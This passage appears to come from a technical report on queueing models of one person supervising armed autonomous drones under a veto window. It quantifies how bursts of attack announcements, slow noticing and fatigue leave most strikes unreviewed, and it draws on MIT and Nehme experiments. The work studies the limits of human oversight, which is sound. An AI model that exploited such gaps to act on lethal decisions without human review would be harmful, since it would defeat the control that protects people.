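The exponential model avoids the collapse because many of its reviews are very short and fit into whatever time remains. Bocquet doubts that so many short reviews are realistic unless the server automatically dismisses many customers as irrelevant. This doubt matters for a weapon because, at a load of 2, about a third of the finished reviews in the exponential model last less than 2 seconds, compared with 18% of all the reviews the supervisor would do with unlimited time. If reviews that short do not count, the unreviewed share rises from 51% to 68%.

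The two-stage column is probably the best guide of the three, because its spread matches what Cummings and Mitchell measured when operators handled drones that needed help. At a load of 2, it gives a loss of about 63%. Review times with an even wider spread than the exponential could bring the loss below the floor if the deadline cut off a few enormous reviews and left time for many short ones, but Cummings and Mitchell's measurements don't suggest such a pattern.

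Under the start rule the spread matters less. With fixed times the shares are 0.8%, 5.9%, 13.0% and 50.1% at the same four loads, compared with 5.9%, 13.5%, 20% and 50.6% for exponential times. Bocquet calls the dependence weak, which is true in percentage points, but at a load of 0.5 the loss is more than seven times as large with exponential times as with fixed ones. For a spread in between, he recommends an approximation by De Kok and Tijms, which weights the exponential result by the square of the ratio of standard deviation to mean and gives the remaining weight to the fixed-time result. A ratio of 0.71 puts half the weight on each, so the loss at a load of 0.5 is about 3.3%. For several servers, Boots and Tijms give a formula in *A Multiserver Queueing System with Impatient Customers* that is exact for exponential service times and, by their account, an excellent approximation for others.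 According to Bocquet, it works only while the load stays below the servers' capacity.

If the drones hold their fire during a review, a designer can therefore predict the loss fairly well from the mean review time alone. But with a strict veto window in overload, half the announcements or four-fifths of them could be lost at the same mean review time.

### Are a swarm's announcements random?

Bocquet justifies assuming random arrivals by noting that many independent sources together tend to produce them. Telephone subscribers, for example, mostly place calls independently of one another. Drones that patrol separate areas and each find their own targets might also be independent sources. Drones in a swarm that shares sensor data and assigns targets together are not, because one detection can cause a dozen announcements.

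Random arrivals cluster a little, since short gaps are more common than long ones. At an average of three announcements a minute, a given 30-second period contains four or more about 7% of the time. The chance that it contains 12 or more is about one in 15 million, whereas a planned attack by 12 drones produces 12 announcements within 30 seconds every time.

The mean rate says very little about the loss when arrivals cluster. Each pattern in this table averages three announcements a minute, with exponential reviews, a 30-second window and the finish rule:

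| Pattern of arrival | Unreviewed share |
|---|---|
| One every 20 seconds | 5.8% |
| Singly, at random | 12.6% |
| Bursts of 3, every minute | 22% |
| Bursts of 6, every two minutes | 51% |
| Bursts of 12, every four minutes | 75% |
| Bursts of 24, every eight minutes | 88% |

The offered load is 0.5 in every row. If the bursts of 12 come at random intervals that average four minutes, the share lost rises slightly, to 76.5%, because some bursts overlap. Cutting the rate to one burst of 12 an hour lowers the offered load to 0.03. The random-arrival formula then predicts a loss of 5%, but the burst still loses 75% of its announcements. For such a swarm the formula understates the loss by a factor of about 14, and a low average workload doesn't show that the supervisor can keep up.

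Anyone with a log can check whether announcements arrive at random or in bursts by counting them in each minute and dividing the variance of the counts by their mean. Random arrivals give a ratio close to 1, and in an hour's log chance alone would rarely push it above 1.5. Bursts of 12 every four minutes give repeated counts of 12, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 27, so the ratio is 9. The counting period should be longer than a burst, because announcements spread over two minutes can look fairly even from one minute to the next.

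Mathematicians have published results on clustered arrivals with deadlines, which fall between these extremes. Kim and Kim's formula for customers who arrive in batches starts from the waiting times in the same queue without deadlines. Those waiting times stabilize only when the load is below 1, and the main step in their paper is to show that the result extends to higher loads. Their earlier paper, *A batch arrival Mx/M/c queue with impatient customers* (2014), covers batches that arrive at several servers.

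Another approach lets the arrival rate change over time. In a Markovian arrival process, the source switches at random between hidden phases, such as a quiet search and an attack, and announcements come faster in some phases than in others. Choi, Kim and Zhu derived the loss for such arrivals under the start rule in *MAP/M/c queue with constant impatient time*. Van Velthoven and colleagues, writing with telecommunications in mind, covered both the start and finish rules, using a computer algorithm instead of a closed formula.

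Their method divides time into small steps and allows at most one arrival in each. With steps of a tenth of a second, 12 announcements in consecutive steps take little more than a second, close enough to a simultaneous burst. The algorithm also accepts unequal windows and a wide range of review-time distributions. To use it for a swarm, an analyst would have to estimate from timed exercise logs how often the swarm changes phase and how fast it announces attacks in each phase.

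## An experiment with four drones and a 30-second veto

Barrer's formulas assume that a supervisor who is free opens the next announcement at once. An experiment at MIT gives reason to doubt this. One person supervised four simulated strike drones, and the drones spent much more time waiting for the operator to notice their problems than waiting for the operator to finish with another drone. In one version of the task, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

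Cummings and Mitchell published the results in 2008. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the same experiment at greater length and includes details that the 2008 article omits.

### The task

The four drones had to destroy 19 targets in 30 minutes as part of a mission against enemy air defences. They took off with a complete plan of routes and targets. For each target, the plan allowed 10 seconds to arm the weapon and then 20 seconds to fire it. The operator watched a map and a schedule on separate screens, changed the plan when something unexpected happened, and answered occasional questions from a simulated commander.

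Cummings and Mitchell compared four displays of the schedule. The table display listed times as text, and the timeline display showed them as coloured bars. The forecast display also highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and recommended attacks to postpone. With these three displays, the operator had to order each drone to arm and fire. The veto display had the computer do both, but showed a countdown box up to 30 seconds before each action that the operator could use to cancel it.

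Twelve people took part, three for each display. Nine were military officers or in officer training, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated military drones. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each completed two 30-minute sessions. One session contained seven events that called for a new plan, such as the appearance of a target or the failure of a drone. The other contained 13, sometimes with two or three within a minute.

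The simulated drones flew about four times as fast as real ones, so during a 30-second veto window a drone could cover a distance that would take a real one about two minutes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the faster pace made the workload more realistic, because the task was otherwise simpler than a real strike.

Vetoes were a small part of the work. With one box for arming and one for firing, 19 targets produce about 38 boxes in half an hour. If one 10-second review covered both boxes for a target, all the reviews would take about three minutes, an offered load of 0.1. The experiment therefore never overloaded anyone with announcements. The longest queues formed when several drones needed difficult new plans at about the same time.

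### Why the drones waited

A drone counted as waiting whenever it did something that didn't advance the mission, such as circling a target without firing or flying through a threat area. Cummings and Mitchell divided this time into three categories, according to what the operator was doing. Interaction wait was the time the operator spent working out a solution for that drone and sending it. Queue wait was the time the operator spent helping another drone before moving straight to this one. Wait due to lost situation awareness was the time the drone waited because the operator hadn't realised it needed help.

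The figures below combine all four displays and both sessions:

| Cause of waiting | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 81.5 s | 57.6 s | 19–299 s |
| Queue | 35.0 s | 43.4 s | 0–182 s |
| Unnoticed need | 263.7 s | 239.7 s | 10–831 s |

All three figures are evidently totals for a 30-minute session, because Mitchell and colleagues list them alongside a total wait time for the system, which averaged 346 seconds. The 2008 article, however, describes the interaction figure as if it were the length of a single interaction. The system total is smaller than the sum of the three means because it counts overlapping waits only once. On average, at least one drone was waiting during about 19% of a session.

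The ratio of standard deviation to mean for interaction wait, 0.71, reflects differences between sessions and between people. It doesn't show how much individual interactions vary, so it gives no reason to prefer the two-stage distribution to fixed or exponential review times. With a strict 30-second window and an offered load of 2, the unreviewed share could be anywhere from 51% to 80%, depending on which model is used. Narrowing that range would require timing individual reviews.

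Unnoticed need accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, although that increase could be due to chance. The queue's share rose from 5% to 11%, an increase that was barely statistically significant. Even in the busier session, drones spent more than six times as long unnoticed as in the queue.

Some of the unnoticed time may have had other causes. The article describes it as time when the operator was doing nothing else, but Mitchell and colleagues included any waiting that didn't fit the other two categories. One overloaded participant tried several wrong routes for a drone, gave up on its targets and left it circling for more than seven minutes while two other drones kept closely to their plans. Under the 2005 rule, that time would probably count as unnoticed, even though the participant seems to have neglected the drone on purpose. Each missed target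 also added a fixed penalty of 30 seconds to the waiting time, rather than a measured delay.

The ranking is fairly robust to such errors, since queueing would become the larger cause only if more than two-fifths of the time classified as unnoticed was actually queueing. Training could change the result more. Mitchell and colleagues did not consider their participants experts. They expected further practice to reduce unnoticed waiting in particular, but thought it would remain the largest category.

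Participants also scored worse in sessions with more unnoticed waiting. The correlation was −0.89, compared with −0.59 for queue wait. Part of this correlation comes from how the two were measured, because a missed target both lowered the score and added to the waiting time.

### How many drones one person can control

Fan-out is an estimate of how many vehicles one person can control. The original formula, from research on ground robots, uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to correct it.

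fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for 120 seconds without help and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention. While it flies alone, the operator has time to help four others, so the fan-out is 5. Five such drones would occupy the operator completely, an offered load of 1.

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list the assumptions behind this result. Requests arrive one after another and get an immediate response, the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs help, and attention always goes to the right vehicle. Because these assumptions fail in practice, Cummings and Mitchell added wait time to the formula:

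fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

Wait time here means queue wait plus unnoticed wait, since interaction time already includes interaction wait. If each drone in the example waits 10 seconds in the queue and 20 seconds unnoticed, fan-out drops from 5 to 120/60 + 1 = 3. Eliminating the queue alone would raise it to 3.4, while having the operator notice every drone immediately would alone raise it to 4.

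The waits from the busier session lowered the estimated capacity by 36% for the veto display and by up to 67% for the others. In the example, a 36% drop corresponds to a wait of about 25 seconds per interaction, and a 67% drop to about two and a half minutes. The veto display reduced waiting because the computer handled routine arming and firing, and Cummings and Mitchell attribute the remaining 36% loss to poor awareness. Only three people used each display, so some of the difference between displays may reflect differences between the people. Cummings and Mitchell present the revised formula as an upper limit on how many drones someone could control, not as a prediction.

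Fan-out is a poor guide to bursts of announcements. In the experiment, each drone had a target about every 380 seconds on average. If reviewing a target takes 10 seconds and the supervisor has no other work, the original formula gives a fan-out of 38. One person could barely keep up with 38 drones if their announcements were evenly spaced. If all 38 announced attacks at once with a 30-second veto window, the supervisor could review three, and the other 35, or 92%, would go ahead unreviewed.

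Adding an average wait doesn't solve this problem, because the revised formula treats waiting as lost time before the operator helps the drone. Under a veto, the operator never reviews an announcement that waits too long.

### Announcements that expire while the supervisor is free

A delay in noticing uses up part of the window even when nothing else is waiting. The effect is easiest to calculate when announcements are so rare that no queue forms. Suppose the supervisor is equally likely to notice a waiting announcement in any second, and takes *D* seconds on average. With fixed review times, the supervisor must notice within *W* − *s* to finish, so

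unreviewed share = *e*^(−(*W* − *s*)/*D*)

With 10-second reviews, this gives:

| Mean time to notice | 30-second window | 60-second window | 120-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 s | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| 30 s | 51% | 19% | 3% |
| 60 s | 72% | 43% | 16% |

The formula doesn't include the arrival rate, so even at one announcement an hour, a supervisor who takes 30 seconds on average to notice announcements would leave about half of them unreviewed. Cutting the review from 10 seconds to 5 lowers the unreviewed share only from 51% to 43%, while cutting the mean time to notice from 30 seconds to 15 lowers it to 26%.

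Doubling the window to 60 seconds lowers the share from 51% to 19% here, but makes almost no difference in overload, at an offered load of 2. Designers therefore need to know why announcements expire. A log could record when each announcement arrived, when the supervisor opened it and what else the supervisor was doing. If a window closed while the supervisor had no other task, the supervisor probably hadn't noticed the announcement.

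The times to notice in the table are illustrative, because the experiment did not measure how quickly participants noticed the veto boxes. A box with a countdown is presumably easier to notice than a drone that has strayed into a threat area. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) gave operators a similar aid, a warning beside the button for any robot that needed input. They treat the time a robot waits unnoticed as a measure of how well the operator divides attention between robots. More capable drones or quicker reviews would not necessarily shorten that wait.

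Slow noticing is also a problem during busy periods. In the MIT experiment, unnoticed waiting increased significantly in the busier session. Many participants with the timeline and forecast displays watched the schedule so closely that they rarely looked at the map, and they often flew drones straight through threat areas.

The forecast display was meant to prevent queues, but it caused the most waiting in the busier session. Participants focused on removing future bottlenecks by asking for permission to postpone attacks, and often kept asking while other drones waited. Each request took 5 seconds to process, and one made a minute before the deadline had only a 12% chance of approval. A warning about a coming burst of announcements could distract a supervisor in the same way. Software that spaced out the announcements itself would avoid this distraction.

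### How participants used the veto

Intelligence commanders sometimes sent messages, each announced by a sound, that a target had been removed from the mission. The participant then had to stop any attack on that target. This was much easier than deciding from an image whether a target was lawful, since the participant only had to remember the order and find the right drone. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how long it takes to examine a target.

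Participants with the veto display correctly cancelled arming or firing 13 times. They used the veto box five times and removed the target from the drone's plan the other eight times, although this took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a sign that the participants understood the situation and did not simply click on boxes. Supervisors can also remove a target from the plan before the veto window opens, so they can have much longer than *W* to decide if they know the targets in advance. They have less of this extra time when the swarm finds its own targets during the mission.

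Across all four displays, drones fired on a removed target once in the quieter session and seven times in the busier one. These errors were more common with the table and veto displays than with the other two, but eight cases are too few to establish a difference between displays. Mitchell and colleagues think the participants with the veto display became complacent and let the computer fire without watching it closely. Those participants also answered the commander's questions as slowly as participants with the table display, which suggests they had little attention to spare. Replanning may have kept them busy, but a backlog of veto boxes probably didn't, because the offered load was only about 0.1.

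Neither publication reports how many attacks went ahead without the participant reviewing the veto box. A count of wrongful attacks would miss unreviewed attacks on valid targets. To measure the share of unreviewed attacks, researchers would need to record whether participants looked at each box, for example with an eye tracker, or require them to open each announcement.

An earlier experiment by Heath Ruff and colleagues, which Mitchell and colleagues summarise, varied the length of the veto window for operators with four drones. Shorter windows increased workload and worsened performance. The operators also tended to carry out the computer's proposed action themselves before the window closed. Acting early gives up the remaining review time, so a longer window helps only if the operator uses it to examine the target.

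## When load slows the supervisor

People's working speed varies with their workload, but the examples so far assume that every review takes 10 seconds. After several busy minutes, a supervisor may take longer to judge each target or may notice new announcements later, and either change leaves time for fewer reviews in a 30-second window. Research relates this effect to utilization, the fraction of time the supervisor is busy with tasks.

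### The 70% threshold

A common limit on utilization is 70%, proposed by Cummings and Guerlain as the threshold above which performance drops significantly. The figure comes from an experiment in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. They redirected missiles to urgent targets while doing secondary tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three separate performance measures and were less aware of the situation. The experiment tested only three fleet sizes, so it can't show exactly where the decline begins, and 70% is best read as a rule of thumb.

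The 70% utilization threshold indicates when the supervisor may start to slow down, but it is a poor safety limit for a veto system because the windows can be too short well before utilization gets that high. In the running example, with random arrivals, exponential review times and a strict window, utilization reaches 70% at about 5.4 announcements a minute, and by then 22% of the attacks already go ahead unreviewed. With bursts of 12 every four minutes, 75% go ahead unreviewed even though utilization is only 12.5%.

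### Nehme's simulation

Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, built a discrete-event simulation to study how a person's workload and a team of vehicles affect each other. This kind of simulation jumps from one event to the next instead of calculating every second in between. Nehme modeled the human operator as a single server and the events as things that need the operator's attention.

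Events come from three sources. A vehicle generates one when it reaches its destination and needs someone to examine its camera image. The environment generates one when, for example, a new threat area appears across a vehicle's path. Operators generate one when they decide to improve a plan that would already work.

Threat areas appear at random intervals, whether or not the operator has dealt with earlier ones. But a vehicle can't produce its next camera task until the operator has finished the last one and the vehicle has flown somewhere else. Nehme represents the flight as an imaginary second server. When the operator finishes a camera task, it goes to that server for the length of the flight and then returns to the operator's queue.

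When an event reaches the operator, the program draws a service time at random from a distribution. It adds any time the operator spends deciding, switching from another vehicle or waiting for information. If the operator is busy, the event waits. The queue can run in order of arrival or by priority, but an urgent event never interrupts a task that has already begun.

The program also adds a delay for events that the operator is slow to notice, and this delay depends on utilization. Nehme assumed a U-shaped curve, with long delays for operators who have almost nothing to do or are overwhelmed, and the shortest delays in between. He took the shape from the Yerkes-Dodson law, which in 1908 related the strength of a stimulus to the speed of learning. Psychologists later extended the law to arousal and performance in general. That is still very different from the time it takes to notice a drone,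 so the curve needed testing.

Two features of the simulation would have to change to model a veto swarm. First, Nehme left out reneging, where an event leaves the queue before it is handled, on the grounds that it requires a decision by the event itself. In a veto swarm, a timer removes engagement announcements from the queue without any such decision. Second, the rule for camera tasks limits the backlog. With five vehicles, at most five camera tasks can exist at once, and a slow operator automatically receives fewer of them. A drone under a veto attacks when its window closes and can then announce its next target, so a supervisor's slowness does not reduce the number of announcements in the same way.

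### How well the simulation matched people

Nehme tested the simulation against an online game in which each of 74 participants supervised five unmanned aircraft and underwater vehicles for 10 minutes. Their main task was to pan and zoom a camera to find a specified object, such as a swimming pool or a helipad. Of the participants, 26 had five identical aircraft, 25 had three aircraft and two slower underwater vehicles, and 23 had a team of three different vehicle types, which demanded the least work.

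He first fitted the simulation's distributions to each group's data and ran it 5,000 times. Average scores, waiting times and utilization all fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the participants' averages. This agreement shows that the parts of the simulation fit together correctly, but it is a weak test of prediction because the same people supplied both the inputs and the results used for comparison.

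A harder test used the middle group's data to predict the other two. The predictions for the five identical aircraft again fell within the confidence intervals. For the three-type team, the predicted utilization and scores were less accurate, partly because the participants had spent longer on each search than the simulation expected:

| Team | Mean search time | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Five identical aircraft | 24.3 s | highest of the three |
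| Two types | 24.4 s | 63.9% |
| Three types | 27.6 s | 53.7% |

The participants with the least to do took the longest over each search. Nehme suggests that the slower pace made them comfortable with spending more time, but he notes that only an experiment designed to test this could establish a cause. If he is right, the extra three seconds reflect care rather than sluggishness. Longer review times can therefore result from either fatigue or thoroughness, and a log of those times isn't enough to determine which.

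The simulation predicted this team's average waiting times accurately, but only because two errors cancelled out. It made searches too short, which reduced waiting, and it had operators postpone searches in favour of replanning more often than real operators did, which increased waiting. A simulation can therefore match an average without modelling the process correctly. This one also understated how much waiting times varied between people, because every simulated operator chose tasks by the same rule and had the same average delay at a given utilization.

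Nehme then shifted his estimates of arrival and service times by 5% to 20%. Errors in service time affected the results more than errors in arrival time did, and had their largest effect on waiting time. For a swarm, this is a reason to measure review times carefully before relying on any calculated share of announcements that go unreviewed.

### Attention delays that rise with utilization

Donmez and colleagues, who included Nehme, found stronger evidence that busier operators leave vehicles waiting longer. Their experiment also had 74 participants and mixed teams of vehicles, and the association between utilization and delay was statistically significant. Adding the measured relation to the simulation improved its predictions for teams with a different mix of vehicles.

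The evidence that high utilization slows noticing, rather than the reverse, is fairly convincing. Slow noticing could not easily produce high utilization, because a vehicle that waits unnoticed gives the operator nothing to do. If slow noticing were the cause, the busiest operators should have had the shortest delays. A third factor could still raise both utilization and delays. For example, a participant who found the interface difficult would take longer to complete tasks and to switch between them.

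These delays occur before a task begins, so they shorten the time left for review without changing the review itself. If high utilization lengthened the noticing delay from 5 seconds to 15, the supervisor would finish one review instead of two in a burst of 12 announcements, and the other 11 attacks (92%) would go ahead unreviewed.

McDonald (2010), in *A Discrete Event Simulation Model For Unstructured Supervisory Control Of Unmanned Vehicles*, notes that Nehme's approach works only if operators can clearly see each event arrive. In a search for disaster victims, for instance, someone may be visible on a video feed for a while before anyone notices. Veto systems largely avoid this problem because each announcement arrives at a definite time and the console can display it.

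### A queue that remembers

A supervisor's speed may depend on their workload over the last several minutes as well as their current workload. Jog, La and colleagues (2019), in *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component*, describe two ways to measure recent utilization. One is the fraction of a fixed period, such as the last five minutes, that the operator spent working. The other gives each busy second gradually less weight as time passes.

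Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, used a continuous version of the second measure. They call it the state of the server, *x*, and it changes according to the equation

d*x*/d*t* = (*b* − *x*) / τ

where *b* is 1 while the operator is working and 0 otherwise. The state rises towards 1 during work and falls towards 0 during rest. The constant τ determines how quickly this happens. With a τ of five minutes, an operator who starts fresh and works without a break reaches a state of 0.63 after five minutes and 0.86 after ten.

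A task that begins in state *x* takes *S*(*x*) seconds. Savla and Frazzoli allow *S* to be any convex curve, meaning that its slope never decreases. In an earlier experiment they ran with Nehme and Thomas Temple, the curve for human operators was U-shaped, so tasks took longest when operators had been either very idle or very busy.

In this model, an operator may get through more tasks by taking breaks. Consider one cycle of work and rest. The operator begins a task in state *x* and works for *S*(*x*) seconds, which raises the state to

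*x*′ = 1 − (1 − *x*) · *e*^(−*S*(*x*)/τ)

The operator then rests until the state has fallen back to *x*, which takes τ · ln(*x*′/*x*) seconds. The whole cycle lasts

*T*(*x*) = *S*(*x*) + τ · ln(*x*′/*x*)

A low starting state allows fast work but requires long rests, while a high one requires little rest but slows the work. The best compromise is the state with the shortest cycle of work and rest, and the operator can sustain at most one arriving task per cycle of that length.

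Savla and Frazzoli proved that no schedule of work and rest can do better in the long run. They took any series of tasks that begins and ends in the same state and rearranged its stretches of work and rest into single cycles of the kind above. None of these can be shorter than the shortest cycle, so the series can't beat the rate that cycle gives. They also proved that software can achieve this rate with a simple rule, releasing the next task to the operator only when the state is at or below the best starting value.

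Suppose that review time is 10 seconds up to a state of 0.7, then rises linearly to 15 seconds at a state of 1. The 0.7 is Cummings and Guerlain's threshold, but the curve and the five-minute τ are illustrative. The operator completes the most reviews by starting each one at 0.7. Each 10-second review then needs 4.2 seconds of rest, so the operator can sustain 4.23 reviews a minute. An operator who never rests slows to 15 seconds a review and finishes 4 a minute, so the breaks raise throughput by less than 6%.

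Breaks help only if the slowdown is steep enough. If the review time instead rose evenly from 10 seconds at a state of 0 to 15 seconds at 1, working without rest would be the fastest policy.

The small gain can still matter under management by consent, where requests wait for as long as necessary. At 4.1 evenly spaced requests a minute, an operator who starts fresh is busy about 68% of the time and keeps up easily. But if a rush of extra requests pushes the state above about 0.84, the operator no longer gets enough rest to recover. Reviews slow towards 15 seconds, and the backlog grows without limit even after the arrival rate returns to normal. An operator who follows the release rule clears the backlog.

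### Holding back announcements while the clock runs

Savla and Frazzoli's model never drops a task, so a task that the software holds back is only delayed. In a veto system, the supervisor's time to veto an attack may already be running while the software holds back the announcement. The delay then reduces the time left for review, and if it lasts long enough, the drone attacks before the supervisor has seen the target.

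On the curve above, a supervisor who has slowed to 15 seconds a review needs a break of 107 seconds, more than three veto windows, to return to a state of 0.7. At 12 announcements a minute, about 17 would arrive so early in the break that their veto windows would close before the supervisor could finish reviewing them. A supervisor who worked through those 107 seconds would finish about seven reviews. The rested supervisor gains only 0.23 reviews a minute, so making up the seven lost reviews would take about half an hour, and a swarm attack could be over by then.

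Short pauses can also reduce the number of reviews finished in time. Suppose the windows are 60 seconds long and a burst of 12 arrives when the supervisor's state is exactly 0.7. A supervisor who follows the release rule pauses for 4.2 seconds after each review and finishes four. One who ignores it slows down slightly but finishes five. The rule maximizes the number of reviews over a long period, but the goal in a burst is to finish as many as possible before one deadline.

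Designers could avoid this loss by applying the rule before the clock starts. The software would let a drone announce an attack only when the supervisor was ready, and the full window would begin then. Until then the drone would have to circle or wait, much as it does under consent. If the swarm found 12 targets a minute and the supervisor could handle about four, the number of drones waiting to announce would grow by nearly eight a minute. Someone would have to decide which targets to give up. Savla and Frazzoli call this kind of decision admission control and distinguish it from their own problem, in which the software can postpone tasks but never refuse them.

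### Reviews that slow from 10 seconds to 15

A single burst does little to the state in Savla and Frazzoli's model. Thirty seconds of work raise it from 0 to about 0.1 if τ is five minutes. Because the strict window stops the work after 30 seconds, a burst of 12 announcements and a burst of 100 would raise it equally. Yet a supervisor who has just watched 97 attacks go ahead unreviewed may well be more shaken than one who has watched nine. Savla and Frazzoli mention an earlier queueing model in which speed depends on the amount of work outstanding. In that model, the two bursts would affect the supervisor's speed differently, at least while the announcements were on the screen.

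Suppose, then, that a first burst leaves the supervisor slower for whatever reason, and the mean review time rises from 10 seconds to 15. A second burst arrives after the first has cleared. The table shows the unreviewed share in the second burst, with fixed review times first and exponential ones second:

| Size of second burst | 10-second reviews | 15-second reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% / 22% | 33% / 41% |
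| 6 | 50% / 51% | 67% / 67% |
| 12 | 75% / 75% | 83% / 83% |
| 24 | 88% / 88% | 92% / 92% |

The supervisor now finishes two reviews in the window instead of three. The loss is most visible in small bursts. The supervisor could have reviewed every attack in a burst of 3, but now one goes unreviewed. Across the two bursts of 12 combined, 79% go unreviewed, compared with 75% if the supervisor had not slowed down. The supervisor would need a 45-second window to finish three reviews again.

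In a steady stream, the slowdown can build gradually, because longer reviews keep the supervisor busier and a busier supervisor takes longer over each review. The next table uses the finish rule and the formula for exponential times. The middle column uses the review time at which the bent curve (10 seconds up to 70% utilization, 15 seconds at 100%) agrees with the resulting utilization. It assumes τ is long enough for the state to stay close to its average.

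| Announcements a minute | Always 10 s | Slows above 70% utilization | Always 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.6% | 12.6% | 27.8% |
| 4.8 | 19.6% | 19.6% | 37.8% |
| 6 | 25% | 31% | 44% |
| 12 | 51% | 67% | 67% |

At 3 and 4.8 announcements a minute, utilization stays below 70% and reviews don't slow down. At 6 a minute, utilization settles at about 78% and the average review takes 11.4 seconds. At 12 a minute, the supervisor is busy nearly all the time and each review takes almost 15 seconds, so the fixed-time formulas understate the loss by about 15 percentage points. The slowdown mostly worsens overloads that would have been serious anyway. It can't start a runaway backlog like the one under consent, because expired announcements leave the queue.

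### From search tasks to veto decisions

The relation between load and speed in these calculations comes from studies of people who searched video for a helipad or redirected missiles. Like the video search, a veto decision begins with finding something in a picture. But Nehme's participants knew which object to look for and learned at once from the game whether they had found it. A supervisor judging whether a man on a roof is a fighter has no such definite object to find, and may never learn whether the judgement was right.

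A visible countdown could reverse the effect. In the online game, participants could take as long as they needed to finish a search, though slowness lowered their score. A busy supervisor with 8 seconds left on a veto window might speed up, finishing more reviews but doing them less well. The existing experiments therefore give little basis for predicting whether load lengthens or shortens a veto review. The evidence that load delays the start of a task seems to apply more readily to veto reviews, although an alarm for each announcement might reduce the delay.

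Utilization also needs a different measure. Nehme counted operators as busy only while they were interacting with the display, not while they were just watching it. That works for a task that consists of moving a camera, but a supervisor who studies a still image for 10 seconds and then lets the attack proceed may never touch the console and would be counted as idle. Eye tracking or a log of opened announcements would measure utilization more accurately.

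Only ten of Nehme's 74 participants had worked with unmanned vehicles before, and practice averaged about 10 minutes. Trained supervisors might slow down less, or only under heavier load. But a 10-minute session is weak evidence of how supervisors perform in the fourth hour of a shift.

Load may also affect accuracy instead of speed. Ward and Martins (2016), in *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels*, analyse a communication channel in which past use changes the probability of losing a message, and they apply the same mathematics to a person doing visual searches. In a veto system, the equivalent would be a supervisor who still takes 10 seconds per review but recognises fewer of the targets that should be spared. If recognition fell from nine in ten to seven in ten, the supervisor would stop about 18% of the wrongful attacks in a burst of 12 instead of 22%. The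 unreviewed share would stay at 75%, so a record of finished reviews would show no change.

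## Which announcement to open, and for how long

A supervisor who reviews announcements in order of arrival can be busy all the time and still finish almost no reviews. When 12 announcements came 5 seconds apart, each with a 30-second window and a fixed 10-second review, such a supervisor finished the first five and then opened every later one with only 5 seconds left. If announcements kept arriving at that rate, the supervisor would still have finished only five reviews after an hour. In the first five minutes alone, 60 announcements would arrive and 92% of the engagements would go ahead without a finished review.

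A supervisor who skips any announcement with less than 10 seconds left avoids this. After the fifth review, they skip the sixth announcement and open the seventh, which has exactly 10 seconds left, then skip the eighth and open the ninth. They finish reviewing 32 of the 60, the most anyone could before the last window closes.

The skipping rule leaves no margin for error, however, because each review ends just as its window closes. If reviews took 11 seconds and the supervisor still used 10 as the cut-off, they would again finish five and then no more. Opening the newest announcement first is safer, because the supervisor still finishes about half but each review ends 20 seconds before its deadline. The other half expire without appearing on the screen, whereas a supervisor who works in order sees every target for at least 5 seconds. This difference matters if 5 seconds are enough to recognise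 an ambulance.

Gaver, Jacobs and Samorodnitsky (2003), in *Modeling and Analysis of Uncertain Time-Critical Tasking Problems (UTCTP)*, simulated this choice with two types of task at an offered load of about 1.2. When the time limits were uniformly distributed, the server did best by giving priority to the quicker, less patient type and, within that priority, taking the latest arrival first. When the limits were exponentially distributed, the order within that priority made no statistical difference, because the time a task had already waited did not help predict the time it had left. Veto windows have a known length, so the time an announcement has waited determines the time it has left.

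Skipping announcements helps mainly when all reviews take about the same time. When review times are exponentially distributed, a supervisor who opens announcements in order during an overload loses little more than the unavoidable minimum.

### Earliest deadline first

If windows differ in length, the oldest announcement may not be the most urgent. Suppose each review takes 10 seconds. Announcement A arrives with a 30-second window, and B arrives 5 seconds later with a 12-second window. A supervisor who finishes A first has only 7 seconds left for B, which is too few. Under earliest-deadline-first scheduling, the supervisor always works on the announcement whose window closes soonest. They pause A when B arrives, review B, and then return to A for its remaining 5 seconds. Both reviews are complete 20 seconds after A arrived.

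Kruk, Lehoczky and colleagues (2011), in *Heavy Traffic Analysis for EDF Queues with Reneging*, proved that when customers leave at their deadlines, no rule loses less work than earliest deadline first. Lost work is the service time a customer still needs when its deadline passes. If a schedule serves customer A while customer B is waiting with an earlier deadline, the proof gives that time to B and gives A the time B would have received later. That later time falls before B's deadline, and therefore before A's, so A can use all of it. The exchange never increases the total work lost, and repeating it turns any schedule into earliest deadline first.

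When all windows have the same length, the oldest announcement always has the earliest deadline, so earliest deadline first is the same as working in order of arrival. The supervisor who finished five of 60 reviews was therefore following earliest deadline first. This is consistent with the proof. After the fifth review, every announcement got 5 of the 10 seconds it needed, so half the work was lost. A supervisor who skips every second announcement also loses half the work but finishes half the reviews.

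The two goals can even conflict. Suppose three announcements arrive together with windows of 5, 14 and 24 seconds, and each needs a 10-second review:

| Rule | Review time lost | Reviews finished |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest deadline first | 6 s | 1 |
| Skip the first announcement | 10 s | 2 |

Under earliest deadline first, the supervisor runs out of time 5 seconds before finishing the first review and 1 second before finishing the second. For a veto, a review that finishes 1 second late is usually little more useful than no review. In a burst of identical reviews, the supervisor finishes the most by taking announcements in deadline order and skipping any that there is no longer time to finish.

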